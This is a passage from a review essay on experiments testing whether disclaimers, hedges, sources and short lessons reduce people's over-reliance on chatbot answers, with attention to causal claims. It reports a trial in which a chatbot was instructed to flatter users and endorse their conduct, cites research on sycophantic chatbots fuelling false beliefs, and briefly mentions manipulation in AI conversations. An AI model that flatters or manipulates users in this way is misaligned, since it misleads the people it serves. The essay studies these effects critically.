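With the disclaimer, people followed bad advice about the jars less often under every definition, but only the 11-point drop in the last row was statistically significant. They also followed good advice less often under the two stricter definitions, though neither drop was significant.

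These rates can be converted into two measures from signal detection theory, d′ for how well people tell right advice from wrong and the criterion for how reluctant they are to follow advice at all. On the logic questions, d′ rises from about 0.26 without the disclaimer to 0.70 with it, while the criterion hardly changes, so people with the disclaimer were better at telling right advice from wrong. For the jars, if following means moving more than half the distance, d′ stays at about 0.57 while the criterion rises from −0.56 to −0.36, which means people with the disclaimer were warier of advice in general. Under the other two definitions of following, d′ rises somewhat, so the result for the jars depends on the definition used.

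The result for the logic questions is less secure than it looks. Neither the rate for wrong advice (p = 0.05) nor the rate for right advice (p = 0.2) changed significantly by itself. Bo and colleagues base their conclusion on the appropriate reliance ratio, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Their p-values appear to be one-sided, because they report p = 0.5 for pairs of nearly identical rates, where a two-sided test would give almost 1. A two-sided test of the ratio would probably give p ≈ 0.08. Each participant answered only two logic questions, and final scores were not significantly better with the disclaimer.

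The remaining participants saw advice that either highlighted GPT-4o's least certain words or left readers to work out the model's final answer for themselves. These versions cut over-reliance on the logic questions to 38 and 37 per cent respectively, a larger reduction than with the disclaimer. Under-reliance was higher than with ordinary advice, at 48 and 42 per cent, but these increases were not significant.

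### Why the disclaimer may have helped only with logic

Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer worked on the logic questions because it slowed people down just enough to interrupt a habit of accepting advice. The advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, so some people may have accepted it to save effort, while others may have ignored it because it was too much to read. The trial did not test this explanation.

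Another possible reason is that people can check advice about a logic question. The question contains everything they need, so someone who takes the disclaimer seriously can reread it and look for a flaw in the chatbot's argument. They can't check an estimate of the beans in a photograph the same way, because some beans are hidden behind others. Someone who doubts the estimate can do little except trust it less, whether the estimate is good or bad.

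The time people spent on the advice gives little support to either explanation. Both the friction and the checking should have slowed people down, but those who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice, relative to their first answer, as those who did not. The highlighting and the missing answers did slow people down significantly.

The difference between the tasks may also be due to chance. The disclaimer's effect was significant for logic but not for jars, which does not show that the two effects differed, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference. I think the logic result suggests that a general disclaimer can improve discrimination, but the jar results are a reason not to expect this on every task.

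The disclaimer also had an encouraging effect on confidence in the logic questions. People who had seen it gained less confidence in their answers after switching to wrong advice than after switching to right advice (p = 0.04), which no other group did. Across all groups combined, confidence rose more when people made the wrong decision about whether to follow the chatbot than when they made the right one.

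### A classroom tutor that was often wrong

An earlier trial tested a disclaimer in a real university course. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave 199 computer science students in Canada access to a tutor built on GPT-4. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a disclaimer about its limitations and urge students to be careful about its accuracy. The students answered a difficult question about databases and could then discuss it with the tutor and revise their answers.

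Revising with the tutor lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, partly because the tutor tended to agree with whatever they suggested. Students who saw the disclaimer lost an average of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The disclaimer group also changed slightly fewer parts of their answers (1.04 against 1.26), but this could easily be due to chance.

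The trial did not measure the effect on correct advice. Each student had a different conversation, and the researchers did not sort the tutor's statements into correct and incorrect. Because the tutor often misled students, general wariness alone could explain the smaller loss. With a more accurate tutor, that wariness might have lowered their marks.

One result does suggest that the disclaimer made students more careful. Their messages to the tutor averaged 26 words, compared with 22 in the other group (p = 0.03). Bo, Kumar and colleagues think students may have added explanation and detail to make themselves clear. But longer messages don't show that students checked the replies.

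### Medical cases with two plausible diagnoses

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested wording much closer to the notice that ChatGPT users see. They asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that always disagreed with their choice and gave reasons for the other diagnosis. Some students also saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". All the students could then change their diagnoses.

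Students changed 15.3 per cent of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9 per cent with it, and the trial found no significant change in either direction. Blanchard and colleagues write in their review that the warning "did not significantly increase advice-taking", which is accurate but could mislead, since the purpose of a warning is to reduce reliance.

The result also can't show that the warning has no effect. The estimated odds of changing a diagnosis were 1.09 times as high with the warning, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds or doubled them. "Fail" is therefore a strong word for the title, although the result gives no reason to think the warning worked.

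One plausible explanation from Kıyak and colleagues is that the students already relied on ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly reduce their reliance further. In earlier research on advice, people moved on average about 30 per cent of the way towards an adviser's view, whereas these students moved only 15 per cent. By contrast, participants in the LSAT trial who saw no disclaimer switched their answers to follow more than half of the wrong advice, so there was far more reliance to reduce.

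The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses. The trial therefore has no separate results for right and wrong advice, and a student who changed a diagnosis had not necessarily made an error. The cases resemble an open causal question in that the evidence fits more than one explanation. The best response may have been to keep the diagnosis but feel less sure of it, which the rate of changed diagnoses would not measure.

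The warning may have made students who kept their original diagnosis more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT. In the warned group, 60 per cent of these students did so, compared with 51 per cent in the unwarned group (p = 0.059).

### Errors that people can see

A disclaimer is most likely to work when people can easily see that the AI is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) created such a task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 pictures for them. It mislabelled 10, always those with one particular mix of colours, such as 60 per cent dark cells.

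In the second experiment, half of the 198 participants read beforehand that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated this with new participants and added a group that classified the pictures without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified pictures with 60 per cent dark cells, which the AI always got wrong, and pictures with 40 per cent dark cells, which it got right.

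| | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no warning | 30% | 6% |
| Second experiment, warning | 17% | 6% |
| Third experiment, no warning | 35% | 3% |
| Third experiment, warning | 32% | 5% |
| Third experiment, no AI | 4% | 13% |

In the second experiment, the disclaimer made people follow wrong advice much less often, and they made no more errors when the advice was right. Participants could compare the label with the picture, so they could be warier without rejecting good labels.

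This result did not recur in the third experiment. While the AI was helping, the warned group made almost as many errors on the AI's bad labels as the unwarned group, and about eight times as many as people who worked alone. Both experiments used the same warning text and gave people an easy way to check answers, so being able to check an answer is not enough to make a disclaimer work.

Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning gave some protection, based on a later round without the AI. In that round, people who had worked with the AI tended to repeat its mistake. The error rate was 24 per cent in the unwarned group, 15 per cent in the warned group and 6 per cent among people who had always worked alone. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from those who had worked alone. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and that is the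 comparison that tests whether the warning helped.

The first experiment, with 175 students, tested notices that gave the AI's accuracy as a number. Students told that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 per cent of the pictures with bad labels, compared with 20 per cent for students told that 80 per cent were correct and 29 per cent for students told nothing about its accuracy. All three groups misclassified 5 to 7 per cent of comparable pictures with good labels. The advantage over no information was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures, and the difference between the two ways of stating the same error rate was not significant. A number may help, but a company could provide one for causal answers only if it knew how often its chatbot's causal claims were unsupported.

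### A short lesson about ChatGPT

Giving people a longer explanation instead of a one-line notice may not reduce their over-reliance on AI answers. The clearest evidence comes from Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text.

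All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a real answer from ChatGPT, and decided each time whether to use it. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction (17 students) | 56% | 19% |
| Longer text (19 students) | 49% | 37% |

Students who read the longer text rejected nearly twice the share of right answers that the other group did (p = 0.025). They also accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but that difference was not significant. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well they told right answers from wrong, was about 0.37, compared with about 0.73 for the other group. The longer text therefore seems to have made students stricter and perhaps less able to tell right from wrong.

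Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply made students averse to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have reduced their acceptance of wrong answers. But acceptance of wrong answers fell by seven points. With so few students, the true change could plausibly range from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 13, so the lesson may have lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount.

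The puzzle format may also have exaggerated the harm. Students who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose from four others, so anyone who rejected a correct answer in order to solve the puzzle alone could not return to it and was counted as under-reliant. The lesson may have encouraged some students to work out the answer themselves, even if they didn't think ChatGPT was wrong. However, they did not take longer to decide.

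Other lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a chatbot in a science task. The Estonian trial had 36 students, too few to settle whether short lessons usually do harm.

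### The wider evidence on general warnings

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on people who use AI for tasks such as choosing a car or finding health information. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Cues that make an answer easier to check, such as sources, had more reliable effects.

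That conclusion rests on few studies. Of the 18 studies in the review's main table, only three tested a general warning or disclaimer: the LSAT and jar trial, the trial with medical students, and an experiment by Spearing and colleagues on misinformation written by AI. According to the review, the measures in that experiment made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. "Weak and mixed" fairly describes the results of these three studies and of the classroom, tissue and maths trials. But there is too little evidence to show that general warnings cannot work.

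The review also shows how little researchers know about what happens between the warning and the decision. The reviewers classified only six of the 18 studies as examining whether people verified the answer, and only two as examining scepticism. If reliance doesn't change, people may have ignored the warning, doubted the answer without checking it, or checked it and missed the error. Each failure would call for a different remedy.

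### From puzzles to causal claims

None of these trials tested a disclaimer on an AI's causal claims, and the review does not describe any of its 18 studies as doing so. Any prediction about causal claims therefore has to be extrapolated from trials on other tasks.

Those tasks share some features with asking a chatbot about causes. Participants read fluent, confident explanations like the ones chatbots give about causes, and the disclaimer didn't show which answers were wrong, just as a general notice on causal answers wouldn't. Some people's low trust in AI would probably limit the effect of that notice too, as it may have done among the medical students. The notice could reduce acceptance more among people who accept most of what a chatbot writes.

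The most important difference is whether readers can check the answer themselves. A logic question includes all the information needed to answer it, and the answer to a question about a tissue picture is visible in the picture. But someone who reads that joining the Illinois wellness programme lowers medical bills can't see the weakness in that claim without knowing what people who joined and people who didn't were spending before the programme began, and the AI answer may not include that. This reader is more like someone looking at a photograph of a jar, who has reason to doubt the answer but can't check it. If so, a general disclaimer would be more likely to lower belief in all causal claims than to help readers tell supported claims from unsupported ones. The evidence for that prediction is weak, because it depends on a difference between two tasks that may have been due to chance.

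Causal claims are also harder to score. Bo and colleagues could find the right answer by counting the beans, but researchers testing causal claims would first have to judge how strong the evidence is for each one, and experts would sometimes disagree.

Prior beliefs also matter more. Many people have views about diets and medicines, and a disclaimer might make them doubt only the claims they already disliked. Nobody has strong views about the number of chickpeas in a jar or an invented disease, so those trials could not have detected this.

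The advice was also wrong unusually often. About half of it was wrong in the LSAT and maths trials, and a sixth in the tissue experiments, where most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. Someone who sees a chatbot make obvious errors has a reason to take a disclaimer seriously. But readers often never learn that a causal claim was unsupported, so the disclaimer may seem less relevant with every answer that seems fine.

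In several of the trials, people also had to answer the question themselves before they saw the AI's answer. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this can itself make people think harder about the advice. People who ask a chatbot whether a remedy works often haven't tried to answer the question first, so they might rely on the reply more than these participants did.

The jar task offers a useful way to measure belief in a causal claim. Researchers could ask people how likely they think it is that X causes Y, show them an AI's answer with or without a disclaimer, and ask again. If the disclaimer helped people tell supported claims from unsupported ones, it would shrink the rise in belief only for the unsupported claims.

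## Why a warning that is noticed can leave belief unchanged

A warning can change someone's belief only if they see it, understand it, apply it to the claim and remember it when they decide. Most trials of disclaimers measured only the decision, but a few experiments also measured trust, awareness or confidence. In several of these, people became warier of the AI, but its answer seems to have influenced them about as much as before.

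### Seeing the same notice every day

A regular chatbot user may see the same notice hundreds of times. People tend to respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. That would be fairly sensible here, since the notice is the same whatever the answer says.

Habituation also makes trials of familiar notices harder to interpret. In the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the medical students in the group without a warning had probably seen "ChatGPT can make mistakes" many times in ChatGPT itself. If so, the trial measured only the effect of seeing the warning again.

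Direct evidence that people habituate to AI disclaimers is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. After each paragraph, they rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. Paragraphs about AI averaged 3.11 with a top banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer, which Todkar interprets as a sign that people had learned to overlook banners. But the difference is negligible, and the ratings can't have measured the disclaimer's influence if people gave 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Placement made no significant difference, and Todkar did not test whether responses faded as people saw more disclaimers.

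Warnings may also work on people who don't report noticing the problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested interventions against manipulative tactics in AI conversations on about 150 people in five groups. A warning that appeared at the relevant moment made people comply less often, but they were no more likely to flag the manipulation or to say afterwards that they had been aware of it. Groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a modest rise in awareness, but the result is a reason not to judge a warning only by what people remember noticing.

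### Reading a disclaimer as honesty

A reader who sees "this may be inaccurate" may doubt the answer, or may trust the source more because it seems candid about its limits. Todkar calls the second reaction a transparency paradox. The evidence for it comes from answers to open-ended questions, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The paper doesn't report how many people answered this way. It also doesn't give average trust ratings with and without a disclaimer, which would show whether disclaimers raise trust.

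Some people take disclaimers as a sign of honesty, but this study doesn't show how common that is. The idea is plausible, since psychologists had a higher opinion of a correlational study when its summary used "predicts" instead of "causes". However, a much larger trial, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found no such increase in trust. It tested three labels on 2,610 people, and the two explicit ones slightly reduced trust in the chatbot.

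### Labels on a flattering chatbot

The trial was about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each participant had a live, eight-turn chat with a chatbot about a conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers had told the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

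One group saw no banner, and the other three saw one above the chat throughout. The first banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how much they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

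The table gives each label's effect in standard deviations, compared with no label. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | "This chatbot is AI" | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy label with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | no detectable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | no detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
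| Likelihood of using it again | no detectable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain disclosure had no measurable effect, perhaps because most participants already knew they were talking to an AI. The explicit labels had small, statistically significant effects on how people saw the chatbot, but neither significantly changed people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels can change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence on them.

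That conclusion is a little too strong for the data. The explicit labels lowered people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, close to the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity, so the two effects may not differ. The researchers had also decided in advance to rule out a meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15. For belief in being right, the intervals for both explicit labels include improvements larger than that. The longest label shows the clearest gap. It lowered moral trust by 0.16, while its effect on willingness to make amends was almost certainly smaller than 0.15.

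It is also unclear how much the flattering chatbot influenced participants, and so how much influence a warning could have removed. All participants talked to this chatbot, and they did not rate their own conduct beforehand. A participant could have dismissed everything it wrote and still felt in the right for reasons they already had.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the labels might not have worked. Flattery may influence people by making them feel understood and cared for, and the labels did not measurably change those feelings. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users but assume that this happens to others. The second explanation could easily apply to causal claims, since most people who know that correlation is not causation probably think of confusing the two as other people's mistake.

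Another possible reason is the word "may" in the labels, which doesn't indicate how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. Suppose someone is 50 per cent sure that they were in the right, and expects the chatbot to agree with everyone who is in the right. Without a label, they guess that it also agrees with 10 per cent of people who are in the wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by ten, making them 91 per cent sure. If the label raises their guess to 20 per cent, agreement multiplies the odds by five, making them 83 per cent sure. They have understood the label and trust the chatbot less. But this chatbot had instructions to side with everyone, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right and should have left them 50 per cent sure.

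These figures are invented. Careful reasoning does not always protect people from false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated conversations to argue that a sycophantic chatbot can make even an ideal reasoner far too confident in a false belief.

### Flattery and causal claims

A person who hears from a chatbot that they were right in a quarrel wants it to be true and has their own memories to support it. Someone who asks whether wellness programmes lower medical bills usually cares less about the answer, so a warning should change their belief more easily. But they may know nothing about the subject except what the chatbot has just written, so if they doubt it, they have no other answer to believe.

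The difference shrinks when people ask about their own choices. Someone who has taken a remedy for years and asks whether it works is hoping for a yes, and a sycophantic chatbot will say yes. Political opinions probably fall in between, because they concern the outside world but matter to people's identity. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju (2026), *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, as showing that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

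### Distrusting AI but accepting its argument

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) used a causal claim about the world. Participants read a one-sided article, written mostly by ChatGPT, arguing that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with seven related statements and their trust in AI-generated information. A control group read an article that did not argue for the tax cuts.

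In the first experiment, with 603 people, one group saw ChatGPT's own notice that it can make mistakes after reading the article. Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI systems produce biased and false information. The second experiment, with 620 people, used a new article with invented experts and statistics. It tested a longer passage about AI's faults and a debunking shown after the article. In the debunking, people read that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, along with an outline of the main criticisms of the theory.

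| | Trust in AI-generated information | Agreement with the article's position |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: ChatGPT's notice, after the article | no significant change | no significant change |
| First experiment: passage on AI's faults, before it | lower | no significant change |
| Second experiment: longer passage, before it | lower | lower by 0.25 standard deviations, not significant |
| Second experiment: debunking, after it | no significant change | lower by 0.36 |
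| Second experiment: longer passage and debunking | lower | lower, and close to the control group |

In the first experiment, the data were five to six times more likely if the notice and the passage had no effect on agreement than if they had one. People who read the passage trusted AI less, so they had understood it, but they seem not to have applied it to the article. The second experiment is less clear. The data favoured "no effect" for the longer passage by a ratio of only 1.4, and the effects of the passage and the debunking did not differ significantly, so discrediting AI in general may have helped a little.

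Spearing and colleagues think people who read only about AI's faults became sceptical but didn't know enough economics to find what was wrong with the article. The people estimating beans in a jar had a similar problem. Spearing and colleagues' experiments also had no well-supported article for comparison, so general wariness could explain any benefit from the passages on AI's faults.

ChatGPT's notice also tells users to check important information, but users must decide which answers need checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied that decision by giving 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about half of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots and much less on the answer itself. Some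 checked everything, and others never saw a need to. A notice that led some of those who saw no need to check everything instead would increase checking, but wouldn't direct it towards the weakest claims.

### A caution at the end of the answer

Misinformation often keeps influencing people's reasoning after they have read a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One common explanation is that people build a mental model of how events fit together, and when a correction removes a piece of the model without replacing it, they keep using the old piece. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) studied ways of reducing the effect in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*.

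An AI answer about the Illinois wellness programme might state that joiners had lower medical bills because exercise prevents illness, and end with a reminder that correlation is not causation. The reminder gives the reader a reason to doubt this explanation but doesn't offer another one. A fact-checker can often correct ordinary misinformation by replacing the false story with the true one, but when nobody knows whether X causes Y, the accurate replacement is "we don't know", which leaves the reader without an alternative explanation.

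This suggests putting the caution first, so that people already have doubts when they read the claim. But the evidence on timing is mixed. According to Spearing and colleagues, some studies found that warnings work better before misinformation, because people can prepare counterarguments, while others found a slight advantage for corrections afterwards, because people then have both the claim and the correction in mind. Overall, the two seem to work about equally well. In Spearing and colleagues' own experiments, ChatGPT's notice and the debunking both came after the article. The notice had no detectable effect, but the debunking reduced the article's influence. Ecker and colleagues also reduced people's reliance on misinformation by discrediting its source afterwards, for example by pointing out a conflict of interest. A late caution can therefore work if it gives people enough information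 to reason with.

Chatbot users, however, may stop reading as soon as they find the answer and miss any text that follows it. Spearing and colleagues kept each page on the screen for a minimum time, so their participants had little reason to skip the text after the article.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Access to an AI answer seems to make people much less willing to say they don't know, which is often the right response to a bare correlation. In Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 3,132 people across five experiments were given six hard questions about film details, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model, and the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong.

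In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| Recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | | |
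| With confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| With the payment rule repeated at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| With AI advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2 per cent for people with AI. Some people with AI must therefore have accepted a wrong answer in place of a right one they knew or could have worked out, rather than just using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. People with AI were also much more confident, with an average rating of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

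Repeating the payment rule at every question helped somewhat. People asked the AI for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), and their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent. But they still declined only 8 per cent of the questions and got about 76 per cent wrong. At those rates, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions. People with the same payments but no AI would lose about 3 cents, mainly because they declined many more questions. Under this rule, answering pays only for someone who is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, so most people with AI would have done better to decline every question.

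The bonus in Vinas and colleagues' drug experiment had no such benefit, perhaps because ignoring an AI's advice is easier than finding a better way to judge a drug.

The film experiments probably exaggerate the harm of using a typical chatbot, because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately gave people bad advice. They found that several stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, and with a good adviser it makes sense to say "I don't know" less often. The experiments didn't include a warning, so they can't show whether one would have made people more willing to decline to answer.

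Film questions also have known answers. When a causal question is still open, a careful chatbot can say that the evidence doesn't show the claimed effect, and a user who accepts this ends up with the right belief. The danger is greater when the chatbot gives a confident causal answer with a general notice beside it, because the user then has to reach "I don't know" without help. Few of the disclaimer trials let people answer "I don't know".

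## Warnings that name the weakness in a particular claim

A general notice leaves readers to work out which of an AI's claims are weak, and most lack the information to do that. Warnings about specific claims provide some of that information, so they should lower belief in the weak claims without changing belief in the others. The trials that come closest to testing this used factual questions, pictures and writing suggestions.

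### Marking the answers that may be wrong

A hedge that appears on only some answers is more specific than a general notice. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested such hedges with 404 Americans, who each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, four right and four wrong. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". Everyone could also search the web.

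| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Overall accuracy was 72.8 per cent among people who saw first-person hedges, significantly higher than the 63.9 per cent among people who saw no hedges. Among people who saw impersonal hedges it was 67.9 per cent, not significantly higher than with no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw first-person hedges followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw no hedges, and followed right answers about as often.

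The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. Comparing the two within each group shows the effect of a single hedge.

| | Right answers followed, no hedge | Right answers followed, hedge | Wrong answers followed, no hedge | Wrong answers followed, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal hedges | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

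(The paper gives the first figure as 92.2 per cent in one place and 92.9 in another.) People were less likely to accept answers with a hedge, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their d′, the signal detection measure of that ability, stayed at about 1.3 with first-person hedges and fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 with impersonal ones. The first-person group seems to have done better because it was more careful in general. Its members followed 56 per cent of the unhedged wrong answers, while people who never saw a hedge followed 67 per cent. Perhaps seeing a few hedges made the first-person group check the other answers too.

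More than half of the 186 people who saw the hedges thought the AI had struggled with that particular question. Readers would probably take a caution on a causal claim the same way, as a sign that this claim is weaker than the others, so misplaced cautions would mislead them.

A caution is more informative if it reflects where the AI fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds, either alone or with help from a simulated AI. The AI classified 95 per cent of ordinary items correctly, but only 40 or 20 per cent of the items in two difficult groups, such as two similar kinds of woodpecker. With each difficult item, some people saw a note on how often the AI was right or wrong on items of that type.

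The notes clearly helped only with the woodpeckers. People who had the AI without the notes did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the notes removed that disadvantage. The notes made no significant difference for the difficult reviews, even though reversing the AI's verdicts on the worst group would have given the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to overrule the AI on a review, even when they knew it was probably wrong, whereas with a woodpecker they could look at the picture again.

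In two of the three tasks, people with the notes were significantly more accurate overall than people working alone, but they were not significantly more accurate in any task than people who had the AI without notes. These results don't fully support the claim in Blanchard and colleagues' review that the notes improved appropriate reliance across all three tasks.

The reviews suggest that a warning about a causal claim should give readers a reason they can use to judge it. For a claim about a workplace health programme, the warning could be "Employees chose whether to join." A warning such as "This AI is often wrong about health programmes" identifies a risky type of claim, but doesn't help readers judge a particular one.

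### Contradictions, sources and evidence

An AI's answer can also contain, or link to, information that undermines it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's, and the d′ calculated from these averages.

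| Added to the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The first two values of d′ are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

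Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. When answers came without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones instead of making them warier of all answers.

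Most people got this benefit without reading much, since 189 of the 308 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people gave its wrong answer 63 per cent of the time if they opened at least one source, 76 per cent if they had sources but opened none, and about 80 per cent if they had no sources. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reading, because people chose whether to click. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. For answers without an explanation, confidence was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without.

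The links in this experiment led to real, mostly accurate pages, and people could look up the answers to the questions. A source would help less with an inference error, because the linked study would confirm the numbers and could make an unsupported claim look more credible.

Three of the experiment's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which accidentally gave readers something close to a claim-specific warning. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People followed 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. A causal answer would give readers a similar clue if it claimed that a wellness programme lowers medical bills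 but also mentioned that the people who joined were spending less before it began.

This evidence is weaker than the results for sources and explanations, because the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in only three questions and never in right answers, so the wrong answers to those questions may have been less tempting for other reasons. Most people accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction.

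People are much more likely to read evidence if it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two short evidence documents one click away. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or say that more research was needed. About 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 1. They were far better at telling right from wrong than people in the experiment with Theta, but the tasks were different. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped.

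One study tested whether naming the weak points in the evidence helps. The first group read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which identified passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim. The second read an explanation of the verdict, and the third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| Added to the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
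| Reasons for uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Percentage only | 73% | 36% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, and d′ was about 1 in each. This result is disappointing for claim-specific warnings, but two features of the study limit what it shows. People who could read the evidence themselves may not have needed a list of its conflicts. The explanations of uncertainty were also hard to follow. One, about whether windmills generate as much energy as it takes to build them, quoted overlapping parts of a sentence as reasons both for and against the same verdict. A plain sentence about self-selection would be much easier to understand.

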